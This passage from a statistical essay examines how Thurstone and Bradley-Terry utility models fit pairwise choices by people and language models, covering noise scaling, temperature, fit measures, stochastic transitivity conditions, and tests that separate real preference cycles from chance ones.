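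Thurstone noted that a proportion of 0.99 is a less reliable guide to the gap between two utilities than one of 0.55. Under Case V, the standard error of the estimated gap is about three times as large. If the kayak wins ten times out of ten and no other comparison limits the gap, the best-fitting gap is infinite. Bradley treats this as a rare nuisance of small experiments, but it is routine with language models, which often give the same answer every time. The software then has to keep the gap finite, for instance by penalising large utilities, and how it does so partly determines how far apart the fitted utilities are.

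### Why only the ratio to the noise counts

Multiplying every average utility and every standard deviation in a fitted Thurstone model by the same positive number c leaves every choice probability unchanged. In the fraction (μ(x) − μ(y))/s, the numerator becomes c(μ(x) − μ(y)), and the denominator becomes c·s because each term of s² gains a factor of c². The two factors of c then cancel.

The result does not depend on the normal curve. Multiplying both of a chooser's utility draws by any positive c leaves the higher draw higher. Choices therefore determine only the ratio of utility gaps to noise, and collecting more of them cannot separate the two. Adding the same amount to every utility also leaves the choices unchanged.

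Every fit has to set the unit of its utility scale by convention. Thurstone used one specimen's dispersion as his unit, and many programs set the noise to 1. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes the standard deviation of the difference between two utility draws at 1.81, which is partly why its gaps in the table are larger than those of Case V.

This convention hides changes in noise. In the example, Case V with s = 1 gave the parrot a utility of 0, the horse 0.84 and the kayak 1.37. A second language model with the same utilities and half the noise would choose the kayak over the horse 85% of the time, the horse over the parrot 95%, and the kayak over the parrot 99.7%. Fitting its choices with s again set to 1 would give utilities of 0, 1.68 and 2.73. The two models would appear equally noisy, and the second would appear to have utilities spread over twice the range. A model with the original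 noise and preferences twice as strong would produce the same choice rates and the same fit.

An analyst who instead rescales each model's utilities to a common range would report that the noise had halved. The two reports contain the same information. With separate variances for each option, a study can estimate that the kayak's utility is noisier than the parrot's, but it still has to set the overall level of noise by convention. Mazeika and colleagues obtain utilities between roughly −3 and 3, and a utility of 3 can be interpreted only if one knows how large the noise is on the same scale.

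The rescaling doesn't change the ranking, the ratio of one utility gap to another, or the indifference points. Mazeika's group fits the curve a·ln(N) + b to the utility of N units of a good, such as lives saved in a given country, and finds the amounts of two goods that have equal utility. Multiplying every a and b by the same number doesn't change those amounts. The rescaling therefore doesn't affect their estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, though that estimate may be open to other objections.

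### Temperature as noise of a known size

For a language model that answers at once with a single letter, the size of one source of noise is known. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token. The software divides the logits by the temperature T before it turns them into probabilities. If ℓ(A) and ℓ(B) are the logits of the two labels, and only those labels count, then:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))/T))

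This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a utility gap of (ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))/T, so halving the temperature doubles the gap. When the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5, the gap between kayak and horse rises from 0.85 to 1.69, and P(kayak over horse) rises from 0.70 to 0.84.

Yellott's result explains the match. Sampling a token at temperature T is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise, multiplied by T, to every logit and choosing the token with the highest total. Changing the temperature therefore changes only the noise, but in a Bradley-Terry fit the change appears entirely in the utilities.

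None of this guarantees that a language model has utilities. The sampling procedure makes the logistic curve hold for each pair separately, whatever the logits are. The Bradley-Terry model also requires the gaps to add up across pairs, which depends on how the logits for different questions are related. If the gaps add up at one temperature, they add up at every temperature, because changing the temperature raises all the odds to the same power, which preserves the product rule. Case V lacks this property. If it fits the example perfectly at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.5 it predicts a probability of 0.995 for the kayak against the parrot, while the true probability is 0.991.

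Averaging over the two orders of the options also breaks the simple relation between temperature and the fitted gap. The earlier judge favours one response by 7 to 3, but its position effect is so strong that it picks that response only 58% of the time on average. If those choices were made at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.5 it would pick the response 99.8% of the time in one order and 6% in the other, an average of 53%. The choices within each order are less noisy at the lower temperature, but the preference looks weaker in the averaged data. When a model reasons before it answers, no simple formula links the temperature to the fitted gap.

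Measures of decisiveness have the same problems. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuning on invented documents affects a model's preferences. They fitted a Thurstone model and averaged |2P − 1| over pairs of items, where P is the fitted choice probability. The result is 0 for a model that is evenly split on every pair and 1 for a model that always chooses the same item from each pair. On a scale of 0 to 100, Qwen3-14B's score fell from 65 to 33 after ordinary fine-tuning, and to 45 when the researchers trained the change on an earlier version of the model and then transferred it. They report such a fall as a loss of preference coherence.

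Under Bradley-Terry, the three-option example scores 60 on the same measure at temperature 1 and 85 at temperature 0.5, although the ranking and relative gaps are the same. The drop in Qwen3-14B's score reflects a real change in its choices, and Nutter and colleagues are right that preferences close to chance carry little information. But the fine-tuned model may be noisier, or its preferences between the items may be weaker, and either change would lower the score.

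### Judging the fit

The most common check is accuracy on held-out pairs. Mazeika and colleagues convert the fitted and observed probabilities into binary choices at a threshold of 0.5 and count how often the choices agree. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) used the same threshold for GPT-5.1, asking the model about each of the 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios ten times at temperature 1. The fitted and observed choices agreed for 92.79% of the pairs, which Autenrieth treats as a measure of coherence.

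High accuracy shows that one ranking accounts for most of the majority choices, which a random set of verdicts would not allow. But it doesn't measure the size of the gaps between utilities, since multiplying all the utilities by ten while keeping the noise fixed leaves every verdict unchanged. In the hand-fitted example, Bradley-Terry has 100% accuracy even though it predicted 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 where the data had 0.70, 0.80 and 0.80.

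Accuracy also depends on how many close pairs the test contains. When the true choice probability is 0.6, the favoured option wins a majority of ten answers only 63% of the time, so even a utility model that predicts this probability exactly would often be marked wrong. A language model with fewer near-ties will score higher even if a utility function describes its choices no better. Mazeika's group deliberately asks about pairs whose fitted utilities are close, because those are the most informative for fitting, but a test on such pairs is harder than one on pairs drawn at random.

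Likelihood takes the predicted probabilities into account. The usual score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the fit gave to each answer, so lower is better. If the true choice probability is 0.7, a prediction of 0.7 scores 0.61 on average, a prediction of 0.5 scores 0.69, and a prediction of 0.99 scores 1.39. Thresholded accuracy scores the predictions of 0.7 and 0.99 the same. Held-out likelihood therefore detects a fit that ranks the options correctly but exaggerates the gaps between them.

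Log loss, the average negative log-likelihood per choice, can't be compared directly between language models, because noisier choices are harder to predict even with a perfect fit. The best possible log loss is 0.61 for a choice probability of 0.7 and 0.20 for one of 0.95. A lower log loss for a larger model may only mean that its choices are more decisive. The likelihood also can't separate the scale of the utilities from the scale of the noise, since multiplying both by the same number leaves the likelihood unchanged.

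A fairer standard is the best score that any model could reach on the same data. Bradley describes a test that compares the Bradley-Terry fit with a model that gives every pair its own free probability. If Bradley-Terry is correct, twice the difference between their log-likelihoods should follow a chi-square distribution. He applies the test to 372 comparisons of four versions of a food product, two of which nobody had compared directly. The statistic was 2.02 with two degrees of freedom, which chance could easily produce. The fitted worths predict that one of the two uncompared versions would beat the other 62% of the time. He adds that when the model fails in taste tests, it is often because some products have a characteristic the others lack.

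For the kayak, horse and parrot with 100 answers per pair, the statistic is 4.2 with one degree of freedom, just above the 5% threshold of 3.84. With ten answers per pair and the same proportions, it would be 0.42, and the test would not reject the model. Passing the test with a small sample is therefore weak evidence for the model.

A model can fit the data very well even when the chooser has no preferences. In the manual for a program that fits Case V, Revelle runs it on 100 random orderings and reports that the fit is practically perfect although the data are meaningless. Every pair comes out near 50%, and the model predicts about 50%, so the errors are small. The program's fit index compares the squared errors with the squared proportions, roughly 0.05² against 0.5², which gives a fit of about 0.99. Bradley's method tests for this situation separately, with equal worths as the null hypothesis.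 For the food data, the test statistic was 103 with three degrees of freedom.

Both of Bradley's tests assume that the answers to a question are independent draws from one probability. A study that collects half its answers with the options in each order violates this assumption if the order matters. The combined proportion then varies less than it would under that assumption, so the test statistic is too small and bad fits pass too easily. Giving position its own term in the model, or running the test on each order separately, avoids the error.

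## Which inconsistencies each noise model allows

A Bradley-Terry model may fit a set of choices badly because its noise has the wrong form or because the choices do not follow a single ranking. Checking three choice probabilities at a time can help tell these cases apart, because each noise model rules out certain combinations of these probabilities whatever the utilities are.

### Four conditions on three options

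Suppose a language model chooses the kayak over the horse with probability 0.6 and the horse over the parrot with probability 0.8. Three conditions set a minimum for how often it must then choose the kayak over the parrot. They apply whenever x beats y and y beats z at least half the time:

- Under weak stochastic transitivity, x must beat z at least half the time (here, at least 0.5).
- Under moderate stochastic transitivity, x must beat z at least as often as the smaller of the other two probabilities (0.6).
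- Under strong stochastic transitivity, x must beat z at least as often as the larger of the two (0.8).

The triangle inequality applies to any three options, in any order:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

The table applies all four conditions to five sets of probabilities, with the left side of the triangle inequality in brackets.

| P(x over y) | P(y over z) | P(x over z) | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Triangle inequality |
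|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.85 | passes | passes | passes | passes (0.55) |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | passes | passes | fails | passes (0.70) |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.55 | passes | fails | fails | passes (0.85) |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.45 | fails | fails | fails | passes (0.95) |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 | passes | fails | fails | fails (1.10) |

The strong condition implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one. Neither the weak condition nor the triangle inequality implies the other, as Wasson and colleagues show with similar numbers. If the probabilities that x beats y, y beats z and x beats z are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.45, the choices form a cycle, because z beats x 55% of the time, but they satisfy the triangle inequality. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 violate the triangle inequality but give a clear ranking by majority.

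With only three options, the conditions are easy to meet by chance. Three probabilities picked at random between 0 and 1 would meet the weak condition 75% of the time and the triangle inequality 67% of the time, according to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010). They would meet the moderate condition 50% of the time and the strong one 25% of the time. Meeting the conditions by chance gets harder with more options. With five, random probabilities satisfy all the triangle inequalities only about 5% of the time.

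### One number per option

Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V, which has equal variances, both imply the strong condition. In both models, P(x over y) depends only on the gap u(x) − u(y) and rises with it. If x beats y and y beats z at least half the time, then u(x) ≥ u(y) ≥ u(z). The gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either, and P(x over z) is at least as large as both P(x over y) and P(y over z). The same argument applies to any random utility model in which the draws are independent and the noise has the same distribution for every option.

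Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, give a proof that doesn't require the probabilities to depend on a gap. It covers any rule that assigns each option one fixed number and makes P(x over y) rise with x's number and fall with y's. When x has the highest number and z the lowest, replacing y with z gives x a weaker opponent, so P(x over z) is at least P(x over y). Replacing y with x gives z a stronger opponent, so P(x over z) is also at least P(y over z).

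In 1969 Tversky and Russo proved the converse. If choice probabilities between 0 and 1 meet the strong condition (with a stricter rule for ties), some rule with one number per option can reproduce them. A violation excludes every such rule, whatever the shape of its curve. Meeting the condition doesn't establish Bradley-Terry, though. The probabilities 0.70, 0.80 and 0.82 meet it, but Bradley-Terry requires the third to be 0.90.

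People often violate the strong condition. Rieskamp and his co-authors report violations in 25% of all triples in a study of gambles for money and 26% in a study of gambles for cigarettes. The figure was 46% in another study, in which people said which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. Sampling error probably accounts for some of these violations, but they also follow a pattern.

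*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) illustrates the pattern with an experiment by Tversky and Russo, who asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the smaller one had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when the shapes differed more. When comparing the two smaller ones, they chose each equally often. The strong condition would require the 67% to be at least 85%. The larger rectangle exceeded both smaller ones by the same area, but the difference was easier to see when the shapes were similar, so assigning each rectangle a single number cannot explain the results.

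The kayak with an extra dollar is the same kind of example for preferences. In an older version credited to L. J. Savage, a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony still hesitates when the bicycle comes with a bell, but immediately picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one. The strong condition rules out this combination of choices.

### Noise that differs between options

Thurstone's Case III gives each option its own variance, which is enough to allow violations of the strong condition. Suppose the kayak, the horse and the parrot have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1.

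| Pair | Gap in average utility | Standard deviation of the difference | Ratio | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak over horse | 1 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Horse over parrot | 1 | 0.14 | 7.07 | 1.00 |
| Kayak over parrot | 2 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The strong condition requires the kayak to beat the parrot almost every time, but it wins only 75% of the time because its utility varies so much that it often falls below the utilities of both other options. The moderate condition holds because it requires the kayak to win only 63% of the time.

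Case III always satisfies the moderate condition. Write s(x,y) for the standard deviation of the difference between the draws for x and y. The difference between x and z is the difference between x and y plus the difference between y and z. The standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations, so:

s(x,z) ≤ s(x,y) + s(y,z)

Now suppose x beats y and y beats z at least half the time, and let m be the smaller of the two ratios (μ(x) − μ(y))/s(x,y) and (μ(y) − μ(z))/s(y,z). Neither ratio is negative, so m is at least zero. The first gap is at least m·s(x,y) and the second is at least m·s(y,z). Adding them gives:

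μ(x) − μ(z) ≥ m·(s(x,y) + s(y,z)) ≥ m·s(x,z)

The ratio for x and z is therefore at least m, and P(x over z) is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities. The proof doesn't require independent draws, so it also covers Thurstone's full equation, which has a different correlation for every pair.

No higher minimum would hold for every Case III model. If the standard deviations of the horse and the parrot shrink to 0.01 and the gap between their means shrinks to 0.1, the horse still beats the parrot almost every time. But the kayak now beats the parrot only 64% of the time, barely more often than it beats the horse (63%).

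The guarantee against cycles depends on the noise being normal. Suppose the horse's utility is always 2, the kayak's is 3 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, and the parrot's is 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 4. If the draws are independent, the kayak beats the horse 60% of the time, the horse beats the parrot 60% of the time, and the parrot beats the kayak 64% of the time. So independent noise can produce a cycle when its shape differs between options. Normal noise rules out such cycles because a normally distributed difference is positive more than half the time only if its average is positive, and the averages form a ranking.

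### Easy and hard comparisons

In Case III, noise belongs to individual options. The rectangles suggest that it can also belong to pairs, since the same rectangle was easy to compare with one alternative and hard to compare with another. In 1976 Henry Halff proposed a model, now called moderate utility, that allows for this:

P(x over y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x,y))

Here F is a rising curve with F(−t) = 1 − F(t), and d(x,y) is a distance that represents how hard the two options are to compare. A larger distance moves the choice probability towards one half. Like distances on a map, d must be the same in both directions, and going from x to z through y can't be shorter than going directly. The proof above used only this last property of standard deviations, so moderate utility also implies the moderate condition. He and Natenzon proved the converse, that any choice probabilities over a finite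 list that meet the condition, again with a stricter rule for ties, fit a moderate utility model. If going through y is allowed to be shorter than going directly, the model can fit any choices that meet the weak condition.

Case III is a special case of moderate utility in which the distances come from one standard deviation per option. Moderate utility can handle a list with a kayak and a horse, each with and without an extra dollar, but Case III can't. Let F be the normal curve, let the kayak and the horse have equal utility, and let the dollar add 0.02. Suppose the distance is 0.0086 between the two kayak options and between the two horse options, and 1 between any kayak option and any horse option. Then the language model takes the extra dollar 99% of the time when nothing else differs, but chooses the kayak with the dollar over the plain horse only 51% of the time.

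A near-certain choice can therefore come from a tiny difference in value between options that are easy to compare. We can infer the order of the utilities from the choices alone, because x beats y more than half the time only if u(x) is higher than u(y). Whenever the strong condition fails, we can also infer something about the distances. In the rectangle experiment, the distance between the two similar shapes must be smaller than the distance from the larger rectangle to the differently shaped one.

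The moderate condition still has predictive power even if an analyst can choose a new distance for every pair. If x beats y and y beats z 95% of the time each, the weak condition allows x to beat z just 51% of the time, while the moderate condition requires at least 95%. Researchers can also try to measure difficulty from the options themselves. In the theory presented in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024), two options with a given difference in value are easier to compare when they share more features or when one is closer to being better in every respect. The paper's measures predicted errors and inconsistency in people's choices. Applying them to language model studies would be harder, because the outcomes are described in sentences, such as one about a horse or global poverty, without a list of features.

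People's choices sometimes violate the moderate condition too. Rieskamp and colleagues discuss three gambles with similar expected winnings: a 29% chance of $3, a 5% chance of $17.50 and a 9% chance of $9.70. People chose the first over the second with proportion 0.59, and the second over the third with proportion 0.72. They chose the first over the third with proportion only 0.51, but the moderate condition requires at least 0.59. Taken at face value, these figures rule out every version of Thurstone's normal model. They satisfy the triangle inequality, so they could arise because different people, or the same people at different times, rank the gambles differently.

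### Several rankings

The triangle inequality follows from the hypothesis that each choice comes from one of several transitive rankings, drawn at random. Take the three statements "x is above y", "y is above z" and "z is above x". In any ranking, at least one of them is true and at most two are. However the chooser mixes its rankings, the average number of true statements must also lie between 1 and 2:

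1 ≤ P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2

Since P(z over x) is 1 − P(x over z), the upper limit is the triangle inequality. The lower limit is the same inequality with the options in reverse order.

A mixture of orderings can violate even the weak condition. The adviser who met in three classrooms, x, y and z, used the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y a third of the time each, so she preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x, each with probability two thirds. The marquis de Condorcet described the same cycle in 1785 for voters who decide by majority. Each ordering can include at most two of these three preferences, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2 in a mixture. If the three probabilities are equal, none can exceed two thirds, so a cycle at 0.7 each would rule out a mixture.

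This mixture is also a random utility model. Suppose the top option in each ranking has a utility of 3, the middle one 2 and the bottom one 1. All three options then have the same average utility and the same variance, so equal variances alone don't prevent cycles. The utility of x minus the utility of y is +1 two thirds of the time and −2 one third of the time. This difference averages zero but is positive more often than not, which is impossible for a normal distribution. In general, random utility models without ties and mixtures of orderings produce exactly the same pairwise choice probabilities, a result that *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* credits to Block and Marschak.

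For up to five options, probabilities that satisfy every triangle inequality always fit some mixture. The moderate condition guarantees that they satisfy these inequalities, because if P(x over z) is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, the left side of the inequality is at most the larger one, which can't exceed 1. With more options, the triangle inequalities are no longer enough. A complete description of which probabilities fit a mixture takes 910 inequalities for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight.

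He and Natenzon give a six-option example that meets the moderate condition but fits no mixture. In one version, option 3 beats option 4 with probability 0.53, option 5 beats option 1 with probability 0.40, and option 6 beats option 2 with probability 0.40. Several other pairs always go the same way, and no ranking that agrees with them can contain more than one of these three outcomes. Under a mixture, the three probabilities could add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.33.

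### What a violation rules out

| Noise model | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry or Thurstone Case V | guaranteed | guaranteed | guaranteed | guaranteed |
| Thurstone with unequal variances or correlations | guaranteed | guaranteed | can fail | guaranteed |
| Mixture of orderings | can fail | can fail | can fail | guaranteed |
| One ranking, with a separate error rate below one half for each pair | guaranteed | can fail | can fail | can fail |

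Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V satisfy the strong condition, but mixtures of orderings can violate it, and so can Thurstone's Case III, which both Autenrieth and Mazeika's group fit to language models. Chawla and colleagues, who test language models against the strong condition and favour mixtures of orderings as the alternative, are therefore mistaken when they write that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy it. If a language model violates the strong condition by more than sampling error can explain, its noise is not equal and independent across options, but its utilities could still have fixed averages and unequal variances, as in Case III. Ruling out Case III requires a violation of the moderate condition or direct evidence that Case III fits badly.

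Violating the triangle inequality rules out every random utility model, but it doesn't show that the preferences are cyclic. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser who chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. If he always picked the nearest place, the last figure would have to be at least 80%, so they conclude that his rationality is open to question. But he may have one fixed ranking and choose against it by mistake 10% of the time on each of the first two pairs and 30% of the time on the third, a possibility their mixture model omits because it assumes he makes no mistakes.

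When a language model answers with a single letter, whether its choices satisfy the triangle inequality can depend on the temperature. Changing the temperature raises all the odds to the same power, which never changes which of two probabilities is larger or which side of one half a probability is on. Within a single presentation order, the weak, moderate and strong conditions therefore each hold at every temperature above zero or at none. The triangle inequality adds probabilities, so it can hold at one temperature and fail at another. The second adviser's 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 violate it, but if a language model had these probabilities at temperature 1, they would become 0.75, 0.75 and 0.60 at temperature 2 and satisfy it. Conversely, any cycle violates the inequality at a low enough temperature. A claim that a language model's choices fit a mixture of orderings therefore holds only for a stated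 temperature, which Wasson and colleagues set to 1.

Pooling answers from several prompts can also create violations. If Bradley-Terry fits each of three wordings perfectly but the wordings lead to different rankings, the pooled choices can form a cycle, as the adviser's did. A position effect that multiplies the odds by the same factor for every pair creates no violations when answers are averaged over both orders, because the averaged choice probability still rises with the utility gap. If the effect is stronger for some pairs than for others, the average can violate the strong condition even though the underlying utilities have equal, independent noise.

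## Telling real cycles from chance ones

The transitivity conditions describe true choice probabilities, but sampled answers give only estimates of them. Answers can form a cycle by chance even when the true probabilities follow a ranking, so a count of cycles means little until we know how many to expect by chance.

### How many cycles chance produces

Suppose a language model ranks the kayak above the horse and the horse above the parrot, and each answer independently follows this ranking with probability p. If someone asks about each of the three pairs once, the answers can form a cycle in two ways. The model may contradict the ranking only on the kayak-parrot pair, which has probability p²(1 − p), or only on the other two pairs, which has probability p(1 − p)². The total probability of a cycle is p(1 − p).

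| Probability of following the ranking | Chance of a cycle, one answer per pair | Chance of a cycle, majority of nine answers per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (random choice) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | almost 0 |

Taking majorities removes nearly all chance cycles when p is 0.9, but it barely helps near a tie, and it doesn't reduce them at all when the model has no preference among the three options.

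Using the same p for all three pairs overstates the chance of a cycle, because the kayak and the parrot are further apart in the ranking than the other pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and p is 0.9 for both adjacent pairs, the odds of kayak over parrot are 81 to 1, and the chance of a cycle is about 0.02 rather than 0.09.

Decisive choices reduce cycles only if they follow a ranking. If a single coin toss permanently fixed the answer for each pair of Mazeika's 500 outcomes, the answers would be perfectly repeatable, yet about a quarter of the 20.7 million triples would be cyclic. Conversely, the share of cyclic triples can fall from 9% to 1% with no change in the ranking, if p, the probability of choosing the higher-ranked outcome, rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

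### Tversky's gambles

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the cycles Tversky reported in 1969 exceed what chance would produce. His five gambles, a to e, ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, in steps of 1/24 and 25 cents. Each card gave the payoff as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge. Tversky expected some students to ignore the difference in probability between neighbouring gambles but not between distant ones, and so to choose in cycles, like the employer who ignored small gaps in IQ.

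He first asked 18 volunteers about the four neighbouring pairs and the extreme pair, three times each, and kept the eight students who preferred the higher payoff in at least three of the neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. These students then answered each pair 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier choices. The majority choices of six students contained cycles, all in the predicted direction. Afterwards, the students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

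For each student, Tversky compared the likelihood of the answers under unrestricted choice probabilities with their likelihood under the weak condition. To compute the second likelihood, he set the probabilities he counted as violations to one half, which can exaggerate the misfit. For one student he changed three probabilities, which gave a statistic of 15.94, significant at the 1% level. But he needed to change only one of them, P(c over d), from 0.70 to one half to meet the condition. None of the remaining majorities then contradicts the ranking d, e, b, c, a, and the statistic is only 3.29.

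He also compared his statistics with ordinary chi-square distributions, which do not apply to tests of inequalities. If a probability has to be at least one half and its true value is exactly one half, about half of all samples satisfy the condition and give a statistic of zero. The 5% threshold is then 2.71 rather than the usual 3.84. With several inequalities, the correct distribution is chi-bar-square, a weighted mixture of chi-square distributions whose weights depend on which inequalities are binding.

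Regenwetter and colleagues write that Iverson and Falmagne corrected the test in 1985 and found only one of Tversky's violations significant, a result that few later papers mentioned. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) report in *Violations of transitive preference* that more accurate methods have since found significant violations in three of the eight students.

In a second experiment, Tversky asked students to choose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. He again screened the students, keeping 15 of 36, and adjusted the applicants' scores to the difference in ability that each student seemed willing to ignore. With three answers per pair, 30.7% of triples were cyclic. The best-fitting transitive probabilities would have produced 19.9%, and a rule that ignores small differences in ability 30.2%. Chance could therefore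 account for about two thirds of the cycles, and only the rest are evidence against transitivity.

### What switching between rankings can explain

Regenwetter's group changed both the hypothesis and the statistics. They tested whether each student could have drawn every answer from a mixture of orderings, which for five gambles means testing 20 triangle inequalities together. The choice proportions of six of Tversky's eight students violated at least one inequality, but sampling error could explain most of the violations. The violations were significant for one student (p = 0.01) and borderline for another (p = 0.05).

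They also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled answers from many people. Twelve violated the inequalities, four of them significantly, which is about as many as a 5% false-alarm rate would produce. However, pooled data are weak evidence about individuals, because combining people who rank the options differently produces a mixture of orderings that can hide individuals who choose in cycles.

Their own experiment avoids this problem. Eighteen unscreened students in Illinois each made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of five gambles. Two of the 54 resulting data sets violated the inequalities significantly, and false alarms alone would produce two or three. But both came from the same student, with p below 0.01 each time, so chance is a poor explanation for that student's violations.

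Finding few violations is informative only if the test can detect them. In simulations, this test rejected the mixture hypothesis for 76.6% of 1,000 randomly drawn sets of probabilities that violated it. That figure is an average over many kinds of violation, large and small, so it does not give the chance of detecting a person whose cycles are mild.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence against transitivity was weak, but objected that choice proportions cannot establish transitivity either. In his example, two people answer questions about A, B and C in 100 rounds:

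- One person switches among three rankings about equally often, as the adviser with the three meeting places did.
- The other person's answers are cyclic in every round, 66 times in one direction and 34 times in the other.

A judge with cyclic preferences and a judge who switches between transitive rankings can both choose A over B, B over C and C over A about two thirds of the time, and both can satisfy the triangle inequality. Because these rates don't distinguish the two judges, Birnbaum recommends analysing which answers occur together in a round. He also asks each question twice per round, assuming that true preferences stay fixed within a round and each answer has an error rate e. The two answers then differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so if they differ 32% of the time, e is 0.2. This estimates the noise without assuming transitivity.

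Regenwetter's analysis treats every answer as an independent draw, but Birnbaum doubts that people's answers are independent. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) answered that Birnbaum's tests of independence have unknown false-alarm rates and that the tests' results do not replicate within the same participant. With language models, an experimenter can make the answers independent by sending the same prompt in separate conversations. But then there are no rounds to analyse, so no test can distinguish Birnbaum's two people. Asking all three questions in one conversation creates rounds, but it lets earlier answers influence later ones.

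Predicting who will choose in cycles gives stronger evidence of real cycles than counting cycles does. Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's gambles and four replications using two models that allow cycles. In one, the log odds of choosing the gamble with the higher payoff change linearly with the number of steps between the gambles. For one of Tversky's students, the fitted probabilities are 0.82, 0.64, 0.40 and 0.20 for gambles one, two, three and four steps apart, so the preference reverses between two and three steps. In the other model, the probability jumps at a threshold.

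Based on their other choices, 29 participants had been classed as likely to violate the weak condition. A model with such violations fitted best for 19 of them, but for only 4 of the other 31 participants. Chance cycles would not be predictable in this way. Some individual cases remain uncertain, since both a transitive model and a cyclic one fit acceptably for four of Tversky's students. But a minority of people do seem to choose in cycles when the gambles are designed to produce cycles.

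### Setting up a test

Researchers testing a language model should use the weak condition if they claim that its majority choices follow one ranking, and the triangle inequality if they claim that a mixture of orderings produced its answers. They then need a null hypothesis, which determines how many cycles to expect.

| Null hypothesis | How to simulate answers | What a departure shows |
|---|---|---|
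| Coin-flip tournament | Toss a fair coin for every answer | Fewer cycles mean that the choices contain some ranking |
| Fitted Bradley-Terry model | Draw every answer from the fitted probabilities | More cycles mean that logistic noise around one ranking is not enough; fewer mean that the noise has another form |
| Any single ordering | Draw from the closest probabilities that meet the weak condition | More cycles mean that the majority choices do not follow one ranking |

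The simulated data should contain the same pairs as the real data, with the same number of answers per pair and the same presentation orders. The researcher generates perhaps 1,000 such data sets and applies the same statistic to each. If 12 of them have at least as many cycles as the real data, the p-value is 13/1,001, or about 0.013. Simulation is less reliable for the single-ordering null because the closest transitive probabilities often include exact ties, where small changes in the data can change which inequalities matter. A chi-bar-square test handles these ties better. Researchers can also check first whether the data violate the condition at all, because data that satisfy it need no further test. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* does this with the triangle inequalities.

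A simpler test for a cycle works when the three options are chosen in advance. In a cycle, all three probabilities exceed one half in the same direction around the circle, so the researcher should conclude that the cycle is real only if each majority is significant by itself in a one-sided 5% test. This requires at least 9 of 10 answers for every pair, or 15 of 20, or 59 of 100, so three majorities of six to four are not enough.

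Searching many options for cycles creates false alarms. Fifty options form 19,600 triples, so testing each at the 5% level could produce as many as 980 false alarms. Dividing the 5% by 19,600 prevents this, but then even a cycle in which all ten answers agree on each pair is not significant. This correction also doesn't account for the overlap between triples, which contain only 1,225 different pairs. A single test of the whole data set avoids both problems.

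The number of cycles has a drawback as the statistic for that test, because a single reversed pair can create one cycle or many. Regenwetter's group gives the example of someone who ranks 102 objects by number, from 101 down to 0, except for one reversed pair. This creates one cycle if object 0 beats object 2, but 100 if it beats object 101. In their experiment, the two data sets that violated the triangle inequalities significantly had 29 and 46 cyclic triples out of 200, while others that passed had as many as 55. A likelihood-based statistic takes account of how far each probability is from the permitted range, so one large violation can outweigh many tiny ones. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, make a related objection to a brain-imaging study that classified people by a numerical index of intransitivity. They argue that the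 index has no basis in a quantitative model of choice, and they reclassify the participants with tests of the weak condition and of a mixture of orderings.

### Showing that the weak condition holds

With only ten answers per pair, a test has little power to detect violations of transitivity, so failing to reject transitivity does not confirm it. The test in Toyoda (2026), *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead takes as its null hypothesis that weak stochastic transitivity fails somewhere, so rejecting the null is evidence that the condition holds.

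For three options with n answers per pair, take the observed shares for x over y, y over z and z over x. In a cycle, all three lie on the same side of one half. The cost of moving a share r to one half is:

D(r) = 2n[r ln(2r) + (1 − r) ln(2 − 2r)]

For each triple, the test computes two totals, the summed penalties for raising every share below one half and the summed penalties for lowering every share above it. The smaller total measures how far the triple is from a cycle. The test statistic is the smallest of these distances across all triples, and the weak condition passes at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 4.23.

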